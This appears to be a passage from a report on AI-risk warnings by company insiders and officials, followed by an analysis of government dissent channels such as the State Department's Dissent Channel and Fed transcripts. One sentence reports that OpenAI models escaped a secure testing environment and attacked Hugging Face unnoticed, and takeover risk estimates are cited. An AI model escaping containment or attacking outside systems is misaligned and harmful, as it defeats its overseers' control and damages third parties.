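Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, though he said the company had acted very responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had changed his mind while still at Google, probably months before he warned the public, and leaving let him speak bluntly.

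Leaving OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not always free employees to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the terms.

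Under OpenAI's terms, a researcher who criticised the company after leaving could lose more than one who complained at a staff meeting, whereas a retired general's pension doesn't usually depend on what he says about missiles. We would therefore expect fewer warnings from former employees than if leaving simply made people freer to speak.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks that worried them. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

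### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026 and posted his reasons on X. He had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI, with roughly the last four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were locked in a race to be first.

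Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed him, said Coxon decided within months that no company could do this work safely while competing with others and with China. So he was probably worried about the danger before he arrived, and changed his mind about the remedy. He now wants governments to intervene, with the United States and China agreeing on a slowdown. A general who has always feared nuclear war and later decides to support abolishing nuclear weapons changes his mind in the same way.

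Coxon was a researcher with no control over either company's strategy, but he wrote about the people who have it. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately."

If Coxon is right, these executives are practicing a mild form of preference falsification, in which they publicly understate their fear but don't deny it. He named nobody and published no messages, so the evidence is only his account of the conversations. It is still better evidence than McNamara's memory of advising two presidents who had since died, because Coxon was describing recent events and the people he meant could respond.

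Two colleagues still at Anthropic replied almost immediately and partly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

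Marks's remark about seniority supports Coxon's claim more directly, because it concerns people with power. But neither man confirmed that executives say one thing to reporters and another to colleagues. Executives' public statements were already alarming, so if they are more worried in private, the difference is one of degree. Axios notes that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said only days earlier that AI was speeding into a frightening phase that was hard to control. City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a 19,000-word essay warning that the coming period would "test who we are as a species", though he was optimistic that people could manage the risks.

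In 2022 the research group AI Impacts anonymously surveyed machine learning researchers, and the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent on a question specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan points out that this is close to Hubinger's number, although the survey set no deadline and Hubinger was talking about ten years. The survey covered the whole field rather than executives, so it can't test Coxon's claim directly. But it suggests that ordinary researchers in 2022 were not hiding much larger fears than some now express under their own names.

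### People who warn and stay

Hubinger and Marks told the public, while still employed, that their employer's work might kill everyone. Retired generals say they could not have given such a warning while serving. Julie Steele, on OpenAI's safety team, also wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

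They were not the first. In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*. Nolan counts more than 1,300 signatures and The Next Web roughly 1,400. The "right to warn" letter, two years earlier, had thirteen signatures.

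This looks like the sequence in which each of ten worried officials waits for enough others to speak first. A company can dismiss one researcher far more easily than a thousand, and each signature makes the next one safer. The July petition was also easier to sign because it put the burden on the government and accused no employer of anything. A signatory could go back to work the next morning without contradicting herself. Like the former secretaries who endorsed nuclear abolition in 2008, the signatories endorsed a general goal at fairly little risk to themselves.

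Security incidents had also caused alarm. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a secure testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers noticing. Anthropic and Meta had similar, smaller incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated, which Nolan attributes partly to the staff's concerns. If she is right, employees got a response from people who could change the policy, which Butler and Perry rarely got when they gave their warnings in retirement.

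Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had far more influence than most of the signatories. Shortly before Coxon resigned, he wrote that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development over the next few years and that this required extreme caution. He said it was risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. According to Nolan, he favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for every company. He also argued that making future AI safe would require more powerful AI. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

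A chief executive can sincerely warn about AI while continuing to build it, because stopping alone could raise the risk. Suppose two companies are racing and are equally likely to win. Each thinks its own system would have an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that its more careless rival's would have a 12 percent chance. If both continue, each thinks the overall risk is 10 percent. If one stops, it expects the rival to win and the risk to rise to 12 percent. Both could slow down together and cut the risk to 3 percent, but neither can bring that about alone. So each chief executive keeps building, warns the public and asks for a law that binds both companies.

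The argument is again weak because it relies on a number chosen by someone who looks better because of it. The two companies can't both be the more careful one. If their systems are equally dangerous, the risk doesn't rise if one company stops on its own, and stopping might shame the other company or slow it down. Marks wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors. Commercial pressure would keep them building even if no competitor were less responsible.

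The reasoning resembles Thomson's effectiveness trap, in which an official stays to prevent something worse. But the Vietnam doubters kept their influence by staying silent in public, whereas a company in this race has a reason to speak. The fair question for Pachocki or Amodei is whether their companies are doing what their warnings imply they should.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation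 that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. James Doyle's case at Los Alamos was similarly hard to judge, because anyone could read his article but outsiders couldn't learn which parts were supposed to be secret. Doyle at least had written clearance before he published.

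Whoever is right, METR is likely to hear less from other safety staff at OpenAI, because they have a reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. If the company's account is accurate, they have reason to check the rules before each conversation, and if the researchers' is, they have reason to worry even when they think a conversation is part of their job.

Steele had called for a slowdown a month earlier in a personal post. Perhaps AI companies tolerate opinions about extinction more readily than disclosures about their own systems. A few cases at two companies can't prove that, but a company would have sound commercial reasons to treat the two differently. The public would then hear many expert warnings but have little means of checking them. American employees also can't invoke the First Amendment against a private employer, because it restrains only the government.

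### Are the warnings marketing?

AI companies that warn about their own products are often accused of doing so for commercial gain, a charge Butler did not face when he called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Critics argue that a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors how powerful it is, and that strict regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, calls this regulatory capture.

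The money involved makes the suspicion reasonable. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Equity is an unusual incentive because its value depends on what other people believe about the company. A frightening statement might raise the share price by advertising the technology or lower it by inviting regulation. An employee who holds shares may not know which effect to expect, so we can't tell from her shares alone whether she is more tempted to exaggerate or to keep quiet.

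Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity was due to vest and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Ramkumar thought his departure was one reason the post spread so widely. In government, a warning is usually easier to believe from a serving official, who risks more by giving it. In a company, though, people may suspect a serving executive of promoting the product, and leaving removes that suspicion. Although a departing researcher can still want attention or a new career as a critic, he has given something up.

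If the warnings are marketing, as the sceptics argue, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says they are more frightened in private, and Marks's comment about senior staff suggests the same. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind, gives some further support. After leaving, he wrote of the industry's plans for society that "there is no plan", and he told *The Times* that he had previously "only told half the story". He mainly fears lost jobs and inequality, which fall short of catastrophic risk as defined here. But his job had been public messaging, and he says the messages left out bad news.

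The share sales may produce better evidence, since both companies will have to describe their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in a prospectus for investors. Even those disclosures will be hard to interpret, because lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of so that nobody can sue over an omission.

A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true, so proving the motive would not show whether the danger is real. Some critics question the danger itself, an objection that doesn't depend on whether executives are sincere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans.

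### Former officials

Governments have paid serious attention to advanced AI for only a few years, so few officials have left office and had time to regret anything. Paul Christiano is the best-known American among them. He helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and later headed safety at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

In September 2026, after Coxon's post, Christiano wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He said most people could die. In November he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

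Nothing suggests that Christiano hid his fears until he left government, although these statements look like retirement syndrome when read alone. In an April 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent. Those figures were already public when the Commerce Department appointed him a year later. His later warnings are more urgent mainly because he now expects the danger much sooner, which he attributes to recent progress.

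He also had no power in that post to stop a company from training a model, since the centre relied on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI has since said that he is joining the board of its nonprofit foundation. He may have more influence over frontier AI there than he had as an official, unlike a retired general who speaks out only after losing his command.

Jake Sullivan's timing is closer to Eisenhower's. In January 2025, with three days left as President Biden's national security adviser, he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe. He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. His warning came after he had dealt with the subject in office. Two months earlier, Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

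Two former British ministers have instead taken roles at companies that develop AI. As prime minister, Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He held an international summit on AI safety the next week and founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. After leaving office he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and said he would give the money to charity. George Osborne, the former chancellor who regretted that nobody had asked the Treasury to plan for a lockdown, now leads OpenAI's programme for national governments. At a summit in Delhi he told leaders that countries that fail to adopt AI risk becoming "a weaker nation, a poorer nation".

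Osborne may well believe this, and he could be right about the economics. But his case shows why former officials are an unreliable source of warnings about AI. Defence contractors hire retired generals for their contacts, and AI companies now have similar reasons to hire retired politicians. Someone who leaves office with doubts about AI can expect some of her best-paid job offers to come from the companies building it.

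### Warnings from serving British officials

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also had cyberattacks to worry about, since November alone had brought more reports of AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Burnham said he took considerable advice before speaking, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

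The immediate cause was a letter sent by the AI Security Institute, which had arrived the day before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI could improve too quickly for people to "oversee and control" it if nothing changes, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*), and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

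The experts put their doubts in a letter to the prime minister. Burnham read from it in front of the committee and had it published that afternoon, so the public could read it a day after it was written. With pandemics, by contrast, Sally Davies never took the report on the coronavirus exercise to Jeremy Hunt, and officials told Oliver Letwin that the risk was being dealt with.

He had also called Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. Burnham told Byrne that some people in the companies thought intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried". This is independent evidence that company leaders express fear in private, but it doesn't show that they express more fear in private than in public, which was Coxon's claim.

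Within a week, two other serving officials, AI minister Kanishka Narayan and Blaise Metreweli, had spoken. Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, was giving a rare public speech at the Doha Forum in Qatar. The table includes an earlier speech by Narayan because its wording and proposals are on record.

| Official | Words about control | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham, 30 November | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | An international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from bad actors; a cabinet committee on AI |
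| Kanishka Narayan, 12 October | Machines should "leave us, human beings, in charge" | New laws "wherever necessary"; shared technical standards |
| Blaise Metreweli, 5 December | Capabilities must not "surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them" | Independent testing before release; crisis hotlines with China |

These statements are milder than Coxon's or Christiano's. In the three speeches quoted in the table, no one estimates the probability of extinction or asks a company to stop training. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents Burnham's four principles as the basis of a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 group of large economies would agree in 2027. Burnham also told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody. Metreweli made more specific requests. According to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin,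 2026), she wanted developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models to outside testers, and complained that the AI Security Institute receives 0.004 percent of global AI spending.

Her sentence about control nearly matches the one in the institute's letter, but she called recursive self-improvement "imminent" (Newsday, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026), while the institute had called its prospects highly uncertain. She may know more than was in the letter, since MI6 works with the AI companies, or she may have been speaking loosely. Either way, she was repeating a policy the prime minister had announced five days earlier, so she risked much less than Nancy Messonnier, whose public warning went further than her president's position.

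In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) mentions quiet channels to Britain's adversaries, who are "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world". This observation would be hard to make without her job. She doesn't say which adversaries or which changes, and the passage isn't only about AI. But if Chinese officials are among those adversaries, the case for a hotline is stronger than public statements from either country suggest.

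### Kanishka Narayan's ten weeks

Narayan's position changed publicly while he was in office. On 28 September, when asked about Coxon, he said that people had to take worried staff at AI companies seriously, but that he was more focused on cyberattacks and biological risks. He called the "logical loops" needed to make AI an existential question "quite significant and severe" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Three days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said he wanted a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

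In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan described a world crossing the threshold into "the age of super intelligence" and promised that the government would take the warnings extremely seriously. On 2 December, two days after Burnham's appearance, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried about human extinction. The next day, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) reported his advice that people open a second bank account in case a cyberattack cut them off from their money.

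He may have learned something from the institute's letter, which was new, and a minister who reads it and becomes more worried is doing his job. But under collective responsibility he could hardly have announced a fear of extinction before the prime minister had taken a position, and afterwards he could do so safely. The dates fit both explanations equally well. His private advice from September would help to distinguish between them, but it is not public.

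Burnham took a smaller risk than his language might suggest. By late November Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, and a prime minister who ignored the subject might have looked careless. When the public is this alarmed, speaking out is less risky for politicians and can even be less awkward than staying silent. That is good for openness, but it makes a politician's warning weaker evidence that they believe it.

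Britain's position also made it easier for Burnham to speak. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so he was largely asking for restraint from businesses that another government controls. Nelson Mandela was in a similar position when he asked the nuclear powers why they needed their weapons. Burnham can't order companies in California to slow down, but he can do more than Mandela could, because he has an expert institute, £500 million of new money for testing and cyber defence, and a year as chair of the G20.

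### Washington and the race with China

In September, President Trump dismissed as a hoax warnings that AI could threaten humanity, while a British minister, Louise Haigh, was preparing to urge governments to listen to the experts, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026). ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

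Trump mainly argues that the United States leads China on AI and would be in a very bad position if it lost. This is the companies' argument about racing, applied to countries, and it has the same strength and weakness. A country that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival it trusts less. Two countries could slow down together, but someone would have to propose it, which would be awkward for a president who has called the danger a hoax. In early September his administration won unanimous support from the G20's members for guidelines favouring lighter regulation of AI and other new technologies. Burnham will therefore be asking the group for something rather different from what its members, including Britain, have just endorsed.

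Nuclear officials faced similar pressure, since a secretary of defence who doubted deterrence had to consider how Moscow would interpret that doubt. But the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles with satellites. Nobody has an equally reliable way to see what a rival's AI company is training, so it is harder to verify an agreement or show that the fear of losing is unfounded.

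American officials below the president have mostly stayed close to his position. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms. Michael, a former Uber executive, may have thought so all along. We shouldn't assume that he was hiding a fear, or that Metreweli would have kept quiet under a different prime minister.

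The comparison is still useful because Michael, Narayan and Metreweli were all in office, and in both countries they said roughly what their leader had said. Whether an official speaks about AI may depend less on retirement than on what her superior has already said in public.

Members of Congress don't work for the president, and their statements have varied more. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used Coxon's resignation to argue for oversight of advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whom Trump can't remove from office, called the risk "scary as hell".

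## How well do existing channels bring out dissent inside government?

Unlike Senator Cruz, most officials have a superior who can move or dismiss them. Some governments therefore give staff a dissent channel, a formal way to object to a policy without resigning or leaking. But McNamara, Butler and Letwin were in charge, so such a channel would have brought other people's complaints to them. It therefore matters whether a channel can bring out decision-makers' own doubts or only their subordinates' objections.

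### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Anger over the Vietnam War led to the best-known channel, the State Department's Dissent Channel. In 1970 more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and it leaked. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them all. They kept their jobs, and by April 1972 the department had created the channel as a confidential alternative. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes one of the department's leaders, who thought the right to dissent was very important but added, "we want to keep it in the house."

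The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) allows any American citizen on the department's regular staff, but not contractors or retired diplomats, to send a message disagreeing with foreign policy. Nobody has to approve the message, and an ambassador must forward it even if he thinks it is wrong. The Policy Planning Staff, which works for the secretary of state, gives copies to the secretary and four other people. It acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a full reply within 30 to 60. Managers may not hold the dissent against its author in a performance report, and the inspector general investigates reprisals.

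The public usually learns nothing about these dissents for decades. Thomas Boyatt, who handled Cyprus at the State Department in 1974, used the channel to criticise a policy that he believed had failed to prevent a coup and a Turkish invasion. When a House committee subpoenaed his memo, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, persuaded it to accept a blend of several documents instead. Boyatt's text came out more than 30 years later, after a lawsuit. He chose not to give it to Congress himself, and wrote in retirement that he had been "haunted by that decision since". He still thinks he was right, because leaking would have made managers less willing to listen to the next dissenter.

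Few people use the channel. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, the number had fallen to five by 1983, and many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. The head of the Foreign Service replied that the decline might be a sign of success. Former officials likewise told the Project On Government Oversight that staff who can argue freely with their bosses don't need a special procedure. Use would be low whether staff were afraid of the channel or didn't need it, so the number of messages can't show which explanation is right.

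The messages seldom change policy, as far as outsiders can tell. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) examined the few that are public and found one that seemed to have an effect, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. Berndt and Holzer argue that dissents often influence how leaders think about a problem years later. They may be right, but both worked for the department, Holzer had overseen the channel, and the recent messages that would support their claim are still classified.

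Fifty-one diplomats signed a message in 2016 calling for a different policy on Syria, and it leaked. The secretary of state, John Kerry, met several of them, and press reports said he was sympathetic. If so, the diplomats were telling him something he already believed. The policy didn't change, because the decision was President Obama's. Kerry had no equivalent channel for putting his own view on record.

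About a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban in 2017. The message leaked, and the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go". In March 2025 a group of officers sent a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the government's foreign aid agency. *William R. Rivkin Award for Constructive Dissent by a Mid-Level Officer* (2025), from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, says they prompted questions in Congress. One of the officers said the effort seemed fruitless, and another said the secretary of state had publicly denied that the message existed.

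Investigators have confirmed some reprisals. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, punished two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. She received a formal reprimand and kept her post. The two most recent formal complaints that the Project On Government Oversight could trace date from 2014 and 2015, and the inspector general found no proof of reprisal in either. But diplomats who go too long without a promotion have to leave the service, so a manager can seriously damage a dissenter's career with a lukewarm performance report that never mentions the dissent.

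### Differing professional opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees America's civilian nuclear industry, created its dissent procedure in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC investigates objections and issues decisions on them, while the State Department only replies to them.

NRC (2023), a directive, describes how employees and contractors can challenge an established position. They normally raise the disagreement informally first, then submit a form explaining it, its importance for safety and the alternatives. If the programme's manager accepts the form, a panel of about three experts investigates. One comes from a list of names the objector may supply, and none should have authority over the objector. The panel writes a report, but a senior manager makes the decision and need not follow the report. Only employees can appeal. Once the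 case is closed, the objector can ask the agency to publish the file, and managers decide how much to release.

The procedure can lead to changes. In 2019 an employee appealed after managers rejected his objection about reactor fuel, and the agency clarified its policies and thanked him. But in a 2016 survey, every respondent who had submitted a differing opinion reported some harm as a result, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. That survey was tiny, because only about three people a year were using the procedure, and it measured what people believed had happened to them. A larger survey in 2015 found that 20 percent of the agency's staff did not think they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

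Even managers have met hostility for dissenting. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's four regions, objected when the agency allowed an Arizona reactor to run for up to 62 days with one of its emergency diesel generators out of service. He complained that senior executives had compared differing opinions to "nuclear bombs". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, one of Pruett's nominees joined three people chosen by management on the panel, which split. The Union has long criticized the agency, but the directive supports its point about who controls the panel.

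In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for deciding differing-views cases from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, depending on the issue's importance to safety. Congress had asked for something like this in a 2024 law, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which favours faster licensing, had discussed reforms with former commissioners and staff. The agency's operations chief said that nobody wanted to "spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important" (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026).

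He has a point, since most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. But the agency had tested the new timetable on only two cases, both from a simpler procedure for decisions still in draft. Under the old targets, the panel alone had 75 business days. The screening is also somewhat circular, because an objector often believes that colleagues have underestimated a danger, and those colleagues' agency now decides at the start how serious that danger is.

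The five commissioners who run the NRC may not submit a differing opinion. They vote instead, and the NRC's internal procedures provide for recording their votes and publishing separate views. In February 2012 the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against a licence for two new reactors in Georgia. He said he could not approve them "as if Fukushima had never happened", referring to the Japanese nuclear disaster a year earlier. He left office that summer. In April 2013 he said that every reactor then running in the United States had a safety problem that nobody could fix, and that the country should phase them out.

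This looks like retirement syndrome until we read the vote. Jaczko had objected publicly while in office, though his objection was much narrower, since he wanted a binding promise that the owners would make certain safety improvements. When *The New York Times* asked why he hadn't condemned all reactors as chairman, he said that he had reached that view only recently. The vote can't prove it, because nobody had asked the commissioners to close every reactor. But it makes a later change of mind more believable, since he had already shown that he would dissent alone. (A reactor accident would fall well short of catastrophic risk as defined here.)

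The other American agencies closest to nuclear war offer dissenters less. The Energy Department has had a procedure modelled on the NRC's since 2005. Contractors can use it, but it covers only technical concerns about the environment, safety and health, so James Doyle's case for abolishing nuclear weapons would hardly have qualified. In 2019 two members of Congress tried and failed to create a protected channel for soldiers and civilians at the Pentagon.

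### Ministerial directions

In Britain, a permanent secretary, the civil servant who heads a department, answers directly to Parliament for its spending, and so has a reason to object to a minister's plan. Gavin Freeguard of the Institute for Government explains that the permanent secretary can formally object if the plan fails any of four tests: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Roughly, regularity means that the spending is lawful, and propriety means that it meets the standards of public life.

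If the minister insists on the spending, the permanent secretary asks for a written order, known as a ministerial direction, and then carries it out. The direction makes the minister accountable for the money. Without one, the permanent secretary may have to defend the decision before a parliamentary committee, so staying silent is riskier than objecting. An American diplomat gains no such protection by dissenting.

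The government's default since 2011 has been to publish these orders, according to the official collection *Ministerial Directions*. A Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament explains that if the subject is secret, the permanent secretary sends the papers to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and tells them when publication should be possible. Somebody outside the government therefore knows about the objection from the start.

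In June 2015 the head of the Cabinet Office, Richard Heaton, advised against giving £3 million to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matt Hancock, overruled his signed warning and directed him to pay. The exchange was public within days, and the charity collapsed in August. Both ministers later told the Covid inquiry how much they had relied on officials' assurances about pandemics, but nobody had sent them a signed warning like Heaton's about the influenza plan.

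The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 ministerial directions in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Most concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Officials couldn't show that emergency loans would be good value, and ministers reasonably decided to make them anyway. The Institute for Government's *One direction* finds that in quieter years, too, most directions settle who is responsible and don't signal a crisis. That helps to explain why permanent secretaries can ask for one without wrecking their careers.

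Directions are less useful for catastrophic risks because they apply to spending. A minister may need one to buy an unsuitable stockpile, but not to go without a stockpile altogether. Most of the failures that the Covid inquiry examined were omissions, such as not planning for a coronavirus or not expanding testing. A similar procedure could require a permanent secretary who thought a department was neglecting a severe risk to ask the minister to accept that risk in writing. The minister would then at least have to read about the risk, but civil servants might protect themselves by sending letters about everything.

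### Votes and transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Central banks ask the people who make the decision to dissent in public. The 12 voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee set American interest rates. After each meeting, the Fed announces how each member voted and what the dissenters wanted instead. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. The Bank of England also publishes votes by name, and releases transcripts after eight years. Its governor, Mervyn King, was outvoted in August 2005 and stayed in office for another eight years.

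The formal votes still hide most of the disagreement. The economist Ellen Meade (2005) read transcripts from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman and found that members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30 percent of the time in discussion, but only 7.5 percent in votes. Members may have been persuaded before the vote, or may have thought a small difference was not worth a public split.

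Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and most members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Fed chair Alan Greenspan disclosed that typed transcripts existed, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore measure how publication affects discussion by comparing what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

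Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee were less likely to voice disagreement with Alan Greenspan's interest rate proposals after 1993, when the Fed agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings. This suggests that publication made members more cautious, but the Fed also began announcing its decisions in February 1994, and the economy then grew steadily for years, which may have left less to argue about.

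Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) avoided much of this problem by comparing newer members with veterans, since both groups sat in the same meetings and faced the same economy. They reasoned that newer members had more to gain or lose from the transcripts because their reputations were less settled. If publication mattered, it should change the newer members' behaviour more. They used software to sort the words spoken into topics, and compared the two groups before and after 1993.

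Publication led newer members to cover more topics and cite more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more carefully. But it also led them to ask fewer questions, interrupt less, and sound more like Greenspan when the committee discussed what to do. The researchers measured influence by whose topics other members later took up. The newer members' influence grew, so the researchers concluded that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

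That trade-off may be a good one when setting interest rates. It might be worse for catastrophic risks, where the most valuable contribution could be an awkward question from someone with no figures to support it. We can't tell from the studies, because they measure the average meeting and warnings of disaster are unusual. Members deferred to Greenspan even though their words wouldn't be published for five years, by which time many of them would have left, so a long delay doesn't remove the pressure to conform.

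Transcripts are excellent evidence afterwards, though. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged. The transcript shows that Eric Rosengren, the head of the Boston Fed, argued for a cut. He had no vote that year, so the public record at the time didn't show his view. The transcript also shows that most of his colleagues weren't hiding any alarm. If British ministers' meetings on pandemics had been transcribed, the Covid inquiry could have spent less time asking people what they remembered thinking.

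The staff who supervised banks had no comparable protection. A 2009 review for the New York Fed found that before the financial crisis, employees "saw issues but did not respond" and were afraid to contradict their superiors. It recommended a formal channel for raising concerns. In a 2013 survey, only a third of Fed employees thought it was safe to speak up, according to the Project On Government Oversight. The Fed was therefore better at bringing out dissent from its leaders than from their staff, the reverse of the State Department.

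Part of the explanation is that Fed governors have 14-year terms and don't owe their jobs to the chairman. The committee also votes eight times a year whether or not anyone is worried, while missiles stay on alert without a vote.

### What whistleblower law protects

The US Whistleblower Protection Act covers civil servants who disclose what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can go to an inspector general or Congress, or to the press if the information isn't classified and no law forbids disclosing it.

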